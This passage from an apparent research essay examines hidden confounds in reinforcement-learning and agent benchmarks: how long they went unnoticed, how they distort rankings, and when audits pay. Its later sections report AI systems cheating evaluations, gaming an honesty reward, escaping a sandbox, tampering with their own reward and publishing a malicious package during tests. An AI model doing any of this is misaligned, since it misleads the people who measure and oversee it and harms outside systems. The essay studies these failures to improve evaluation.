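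Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability or the shortcut. Castro (2025) collects examples from Atari in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced only the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow on a short version of the benchmark until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly.

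The rising scores reflected real improvement, though researchers were partly wrong about what the agents were improving at. The CoinRun agents learned to avoid obstacles on new levels, and observations helped on SMAC as a whole.

Near-perfect scores did not always lead to a quick check for confounds. They may have done so for SMAC, whose open-loop test came after scores had levelled off. But CoinRun agents solved 98% of test levels in the first paper, and the test with a moved coin came more than two years later.

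### Watching agents and reading importance maps can mislead

Greydanus and colleagues showed that watching an agent play can reveal little about what it relies on. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari images to encode the action a strong player would most probably take. One group of agents trained with these hints, and a control group trained with random pixels in the same place. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play.

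They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching videos of both, 48% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35% chose the control agent. After seeing the same videos with importance maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 58% chose the control agent.

The maps clearly helped here, which counts against the premise. But a bright spot on the hint pixels was obviously suspicious because a sensible player would ignore that part of the screen. Bright spots look reassuring when they fall on an object that a good player would also watch.

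This is roughly what happened with CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that failed only about 1 in 200 levels. Their attribution maps showed that seeing a coin raised the critic's estimate of success. In one case the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. In training, a visible coin always meant that the end of the level was near, so a critic would learn to respond to it whether or not the policy pursued it. The maps therefore did not establish that the agent was pursuing the coin, although that is the natural interpretation.

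Hilton's team did more than most to check their interpretation. They edited the network to make it blind to buzzsaws, and the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. They made a similar edit for one type of enemy but not for the coin. The researchers who moved the coin later ran this same agent on their altered levels, and it too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. (Those levels also lacked two small squares that had shown the agent its speed, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

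Langosco and colleagues also made importance maps of their own agent. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat to the critic. The agents' behaviour on altered levels was much clearer evidence.

Such checks were rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers that cited the main methods for making importance maps. They found 46 claims about agents that were based on these maps, spread over 11 papers. Only three of the claims had further experimental support, which in one case consisted of more maps.

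In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often break a tunnel through the bricks, and importance maps highlight it, so researchers had inferred that the agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues also tested this popular claim by mirroring the bricks, and the highlight did not move with the tunnel. They recommend using the maps to find hypotheses, not to confirm them.

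The history of Pong supports that advice. Greydanus's team warned that their agent had overfitted to its opponent, but more than six years passed before anyone published a test with an altered opponent.

### Cheap probes existed, but nobody required them

The idea behind the SMAC probe was well known before SMAC existed. Machado and colleagues recall that participants at a 2015 workshop discussed the need to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop behaviour. SMAC appeared four years later without an open-loop baseline, and at least three more years passed before Ellis's team trained one. They had to change little more than the input to two existing algorithms. The CoinRun test took little compute. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and testing an already trained agent takes far less time.

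Nobody asked for a probe, perhaps partly because the formal description of a benchmark makes it sound harder than it is. Researchers describe SMAC as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several agents each see part of a changing state. The model includes a function T(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that state s′ follows when the agents take the joint action **a** in state s. The definition allows T to assign probability 1 to a single next state every time, so a benchmark that a fixed list of actions solves can still satisfy the definition.

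Castro describes this as a general problem. Researchers define algorithms for an abstract decision process, then test them on software, and they seldom explain how the two are related. For example, some Atari games give the player several lives, and the software can end an episode either when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Two widely used libraries default to the first option and two to the second, and the choice can greatly affect DQN's score.

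Castro recommends that authors state exactly how the software corresponds to the formal model. For SMAC, that would have meant specifying how much the starting state varies, and a reader might then have asked whether agents needed to look at it. Such a statement would not have helped with CoinRun, because the CoinRun paper did describe the layout.

Incentives probably mattered too. Castro argues that the success of programs such as DQN has led the field to favour work that raises scores over work that explains them. When scores on one benchmark become hard to improve, researchers have a reason to move to another where progress is easier to show. Benchmark designers also have little to gain from probing a new benchmark, since a high probe score makes it less attractive. But Castro argues from examples and does not measure what reviewers ask for, so the evidence about reviewers is indirect.

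The 2013 paper that introduced the Atari benchmark included another safeguard, which was to split the games into one group for tuning an algorithm's settings and another for the final evaluation. By 2017, Machado and colleagues found that researchers followed this split inconsistently, with some tuning on all the games and others tuning on each game separately. Later papers also recommended the split, but Castro reports in 2025 that it has become less common.

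This premise is easy to overstate in hindsight. It explains the delay in finding SMAC's confound much better than the delays for CoinRun and Pong. An open-loop probe would have exposed SMAC's confound, but a reviewer in 2018 who insisted on the standard probes would probably still have approved CoinRun. Somebody first had to suspect the coin in CoinRun and the opponent in Pong.

Castro and Machado and colleagues all praise the Atari games because independent developers made them, so no researcher could design them to favour a particular method. However, those developers had no reason to check whether a program could win without watching the ball. Benchmarks that researchers build themselves have a different weakness. Cobbe's team kept CoinRun simple so that existing algorithms could solve it, and placing the coin at the end of every level fits that aim.

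### Changing a popular benchmark is expensive

Once many papers report scores on a benchmark, changing its rules makes their results harder to compare with new ones. Repeating the old experiments can take enormous amounts of computing. When Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, they ran DQN five times on each of 60 games, for 200 million frames per run. The total was 60 billion frames, or about 32 years of play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second. The original DQN results used a single run per game.

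Machado's team published full results under the new rules for only two learning algorithms. Researchers with a new method had many more scores to compare it with under the old rules, which gave them a reason to keep using the deterministic games even if they understood the problem.

However, keeping the old rules preserved less comparability than researchers may have thought, because the old scores were not very comparable to begin with. Machado's team lists differences in how papers ended episodes, chose settings, counted training data and added randomness, and notes that researchers often ignored these differences when comparing results. Castro finds that the problem persists. Published Atari experiments range from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of games.

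The change would also have had a limited effect on ordinary algorithms. Machado's team saw lower scores for DQN and Sarsa than earlier published results on only three games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

CoinRun might have needed an even smaller change. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. A designer could have varied the coin's position this way without altering the obstacles or most of the route.

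The difficulty of changing a benchmark explains only why confounds were fixed late. Researchers can test for a confound without changing the official version, as Ellis's team did with SMAC before releasing SMACv2 as a separate benchmark. The explanation fits Atari between 2015 and 2017 but does little to explain why researchers took so long to test CoinRun or Pong.

### Confounds that nobody has found

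The table can include only confounds that somebody has found. An undetected confound in a 2013 benchmark has already lasted 13 years, but its lag is not counted. The average lag in the table is therefore likely to be too short.

The same effect makes recent benchmarks look better than they are. Suppose researchers have the same chance of finding a given confound in every year after a benchmark's release, and take five years on average to find it.

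| Time since the benchmarks' release | Share of confounds found so far | Average lag of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% | 0.9 years |
| 12 years | 91% | 3.8 years |

The detection rate is identical in both rows. The newer benchmarks have a shorter average lag only because nobody has yet found the confounds in them that take longer to detect.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers have more reason to examine a benchmark with hundreds of users than one with ten, and they can more easily test a game whose code they can edit. They may also be less likely to publish a check that finds no confound. The six cases are therefore useful as examples of what sometimes goes wrong, but not for estimating what proportion of benchmarks contain a confound or how long detection usually takes.

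### Why the newest lags are shorter

Designers and users have quickly found flaws in some recent benchmarks for language-model agents. Users reported defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months, and the team that repaired CVE-Bench found its flaws before release. The effect just described explains part of the contrast with older benchmarks, because a flaw in a benchmark from 2025 cannot yet have gone unnoticed for three years. Better audits, stronger agents and simpler flaws could each explain some of the rest.

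Automated audits are too recent to explain how most of these flaws were found. BenchGuard and BenchJack appeared in April and May 2026, after researchers had found many of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench. The 2025 checklist may have helped by giving people a list of things to look for, and automated tools could help people find flaws sooner in benchmarks released from now on.

Stronger agents make flaws in graders easier to see. A language model that copies a published fix or edits a test leaves a written record of what it did, and the designers of CVE-Bench became suspicious because their agents succeeded too easily. Stronger agents did not expose the flaw in CoinRun, because an agent that got better at running right scored higher and nothing in its record looked odd.

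The flaws are also often easier to confirm. If an agent can get full marks without doing any work, there is little doubt that the benchmark is flawed, whereas the CoinRun test needed altered levels and a baseline for how often the agent reached the coin by accident.

LIBERO allows a rough comparison because its confound is of the older type, a feature of the scene that always accompanies the task. Researchers published the first tests in late 2025, when interest in auditing was already high, yet the lag was 2 to 3 years, about the same as CoinRun's. This suggests that the lag depends more on the type of flaw than on the year, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

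Researchers could better separate these explanations by planting new, undocumented confounds in older environments and recording how quickly current audit tools find them. CoinRun and SMAC would be poor choices because the language models behind the tools were probably trained on text describing their flaws.

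## What it costs when a confound is missed

A missed confound can waste research effort, produce false rankings of methods, mislead people who rely on the scores, and teach agents behaviour that persists after deployment. Researchers have measured the effect on rankings several times. The other harms are harder to measure, and there is little public documentation of the wrong decisions that resulted.

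### Research effort

SMAC had over 600 citations by the time Ellis and colleagues tested it, but a paper can cite a benchmark without using it in experiments. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) records the environments used in 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. Of these, 37 tested on SMAC, although it did not exist for the first three years of that period. The collection does not cover the whole field, so the total number of papers that tested on SMAC is probably well above 37 and well below 600.

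For a rough estimate, suppose that a paper takes one person-year and that experiments on SMAC account for a quarter of it. Suppose also that the only wasted experiments were those on the four maps, of the twelve described earlier, where open-loop policies did as well as ordinary ones. The wasted work would then be about 3 person-years for the 37 papers, and 50 for 600 papers.

Even the lower figure may be too high. QMIX and MAPPO, which researchers had compared on SMAC for years, also won many of the randomized battles in SMACv2, so the earlier work on SMAC was still useful. Without SMAC, those researchers would have used another benchmark, which might also have had faults.

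The estimate also leaves out any useful methods that researchers abandoned because of the confound, a loss nobody has measured. A method that helps agents react to the unexpected may bring no gain on a map that a fixed list of actions can win, so its inventors may have abandoned it. Many of the papers in Gorsane and colleagues' collection used only one environment, so researchers often had no second benchmark with which to catch such a mistake.

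### Two versions of Hopper

Two popular benchmark collections, OpenAI's Gym and DeepMind's Control Suite, each have their own version of the one-legged hopper. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained the same algorithms on both versions and reached different conclusions about which algorithm was best.

In the Gym version, the model-based algorithms MBPO and ALM, which learn to predict what the environment will do, matched or beat SAC, which does not. In the DeepMind version, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who had tested on only one version could have recommended model-based learning for hopping or advised against it, depending on the version. Either conclusion would have been premature, because a newer model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version.

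DeepMind's hopper has an extra joint and a different reward from Gym's, and its runs continue after a fall. Voelcker and colleagues also tested the Gym hopper without ending the run at a fall. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the early ending doesn't explain ALM's failure on the DeepMind version.

DIAYN is an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn a set of "skills" that are easy to tell apart. In the original experiments on Gym, where each run ended if the hopper fell, the hopper learned a variety of movements. When Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the DeepMind version, which lacks that rule, it fell into various motionless poses, which are also easy to tell apart. Part of DIAYN's apparent success therefore seems to have come from the rule. This is a confound if researchers take the movements as evidence that DIAYN discovers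 useful skills by itself. The other differences between the versions may just mean that they are two different tasks with the same name.

### A reward that changed without a new version number

Repairing a benchmark can also create false rankings. In Meta-World, a single agent learns to perform 10 or 50 tasks with a robot arm. Its developers replaced the original reward functions (V1) with new ones (V2) without clearly marking the change. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step reached about 1,200 under V1 but could not exceed 10 under V2.

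McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (*Meta-World+*, 2025) found that later papers had compared scores from the two versions as if they were equivalent. They ran three methods under each reward and listed their results alongside those from a comparison published in 2024. The table gives success rates in per cent on the set of 10 tasks.

| Method | Published comparison | All methods with V1 | All methods with V2 |
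|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

SM came last in the published comparison but first when all three methods were trained with the same reward. Its published score closely matches its result under the V1 reward, while the other two methods' published scores are closer to their V2 results. On the 50-task set, MOORE's published lead over SM was 12 points, but the two were less than a point apart when both used V1 or both used V2.

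These results undermine the claim that MOORE is far better than SM, but they do not establish that SM is the best method. SM's lead over MOORE with V2 is under two points, and McLean and colleagues used their own implementations. Their PaCo implementation scored 12 points below the published figure.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explained in an appendix that the developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems, but researchers who copied older scores into their tables could still miss the change. McLean and colleagues recommend numbering every version of a benchmark and rerunning older methods instead of copying their scores. Their new release lets users choose either version of the reward.

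### Why rankings often survive

In other cases, rankings hardly changed when researchers replaced or corrected the test. In the best-known example, from image recognition, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, yet the order of the models stayed almost the same. The best ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

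Researchers had feared that years of tuning on the same test images had produced false progress. The newer models kept their lead on the new images, which is good evidence against that but much weaker evidence that the benchmarks contain no confound. The new images came from the same sources and went through the same selection, so they would probably share any confound in the originals, as CoinRun levels from new seeds do.

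Rankings also often change little when wrong answers in a benchmark are corrected. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a Kendall's τ of 0.90 between the rankings before and after correction. If there were no ties, 95% of model pairs kept their order. The repairs to Terminal-Bench moved agents by at most three places.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the efficiency of computer programs, notes that a wrong label is "wrong for every model at once", so much of its effect cancels out when researchers compare two models. In a simulation with 15% of the labels corrupted at random, the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, compared with 1.52 points if each model had faced its own set of wrong labels.

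A confound does not always cancel out this way, because it raises only the scores of agents that use it. When the opponent in Pong stood still, IMPALA went from fifth of six agents to first. Sticky actions, by contrast, mattered for comparisons with the Brute but would have made little difference to a comparison between two algorithms like DQN.

Enough label errors can also reorder a leaderboard. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one part of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns questions into database queries. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten.

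They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran all 16 open-source agents from its leaderboard. Some agents moved by as many as nine places. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the agents' rankings on the original and corrected versions of the sample was only 0.32. The choice of questions is unlikely to be the main cause, since the ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. With only 100 questions, though, agents a few points apart can easily swap places.

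Researchers can also produce a wrong ranking just by choosing which tasks to report, even if no individual task has a flaw. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, in which QMIX clearly beat an older algorithm, VDN, across 14 maps. On a plausible selection of six maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

### Decisions based on scores

Reliance on benchmark scores is easy to document, but decisions changed by a confounded score are much harder to find. In one clear case of a wrong public claim, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported in February 2025 that its system for writing CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, had produced some that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels, and a number turned out to be bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation (Import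 AI, 2025). The company apologized and promised to revise the results, according to an update to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

OpenAI has relied on software benchmarks in safety decisions, but the available record does not show that a flawed score ever put a model in the wrong risk category. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI later acknowledged the risk of flawed evaluations "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities".

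A grader that accepts incorrect fixes makes a model look more capable than it is, which could mislead a customer but would tend to make a safety team more cautious. A grader that rejects correct fixes could lead the same team to underestimate a dangerous ability. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found mostly the second kind of error.

Governments use such tests too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writes that evaluations can inform decisions about real-world use. In 2025 it searched its own records for cheating and found that success was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks:

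- On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug. Removing these passes would lower its score by about one percentage point.
- On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 found a published solution online in three instances and o3 in one.
- On an internal version of CVE-Bench with 15 tasks, several models passed tasks without using the intended weakness. GPT-4o took one server offline by flooding it with random data.

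CAISI says its search may have missed some cases. Its figures are also far below the rates METR and Cursor found with other models and setups, so they can't be applied to evaluations in general. Still, they suggest that many scores from that time were only slightly wrong.

Well-documented cases of companies buying a model because of a confounded score are even harder to find. Companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a model, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such purchases are rare.

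### Wrong behaviour carried into use

The CoinRun agents that learned the wrong goal did no harm because nobody uses them. The risk is greater when a developer trains a commercial model on flawed tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training environments that reward cheating, or that a model cannot solve without cheating, as disproportionate contributors to misaligned behaviour.

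In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of such cheating. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

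Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments to test their effect. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. This is strong evidence that flawed tasks can teach behaviour that spreads to other situations. But the training used a higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training would, and the attacks happened only in simulation.

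The link to real harm is less certain. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It later investigated the biased reasoning behind the most serious incident and found no single root cause in training. Such reasoning did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, which it probably would have if the environments had directly rewarded it.

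A fault in the tests was also a more immediate cause of these incidents. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. A careless evaluation can do damage directly, even if it doesn't distort a score or teach a model anything.

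### What late discoveries were good for

Some confounds became useful once researchers knew about them. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun's fixed coin as a simple way to study goal misgeneralization, and Delfosse and colleagues used the opponent's paddle in Pong to show what importance maps can miss. In its experiment, Anthropic reused environments that its own quality control had rejected.

A confound can bring these benefits even when it is found early. Designers who find one before release can publish the flawed version as a research tool alongside the corrected one. But they may be less likely to do so, and a flaw in a benchmark that hundreds of people have used is a more persuasive example than one planted for the purpose.

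Auditing also delays release. A month's delay matters little for a benchmark that people will use for ten years, but it matters more when models improve so quickly that a new test may be too easy within a year.

### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an audit costs A and rerunning published experiments after someone finds a flaw costs R. Let p be the chance that the audit finds a flaw that would otherwise be discovered only after publication. The audit saves money on average if p × R is greater than A, so it breaks even when p = A/R.

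The checks with probe agents described earlier would take about 6,000 GPU-hours for a suite of 16 games, or $12,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Four weeks of a researcher's time, at an assumed $2,000 per week, would add $8,000, so the audit would cost about $20,000.

For the reruns, suppose each paper compares three methods on Meta-World's sets of 10 and 50 tasks, with ten runs per method on each set. On one A100 processor, McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours for the 10-task set and 25 hours for the 50-task set. Each paper then needs 3 × 10 × 31 = 930 GPU-hours, which cost $1,860 at $2 per hour. A week of work adds $2,000, for a total of $3,860 per paper.

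| Papers to rerun | Price of the reruns | Break-even chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $19,300 | Over 100%, so the audit never pays |
| 37 | $142,820 | 14% |
| 600 | $2,316,000 | 0.9% |

If 30% of new benchmarks contain a serious confound and the audit catches half of them, then p, the chance that the audit catches one in a given benchmark, is 15%. The audit would then just break even if 37 papers used the benchmark, and would save much more than it costs if 600 did. Both percentages are guesses, because nobody knows how common confounds are. Designers cannot know in advance how popular their benchmark will be. If they count a month's delay as a $10,000 cost, the break-even value of p for 37 papers rises to 21%.

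The assumption that every paper's experiments are rerun favors the audit. If only one in five papers had its experiments rerun, the break-even chance for 37 papers would be 70%. But the other papers' uncorrected results would then remain in the literature, and this calculation leaves out the false rankings and bad decisions that may follow.

Cheaper checks are much easier to justify. Running a do-nothing agent and testing whether the goal ever moves might cost $500, which breaks even at a 0.35% chance of sparing 37 papers a rerun at the price above. Tu and colleagues audited 50 language-model tasks for under $15 and spent about an hour checking the results. At the same wage, the total is roughly $65, which breaks even at a 2% chance of sparing a single paper a rerun. Designers can start with these checks and pay for the full set of probes if they expect many users.

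Designers pay for the audit, however, while most of the savings go to the benchmark's users. With 37 papers, the designers would spend $20,000 to save other research groups up to $142,820, so an audit can be worthwhile for the field but a poor investment for the designers.
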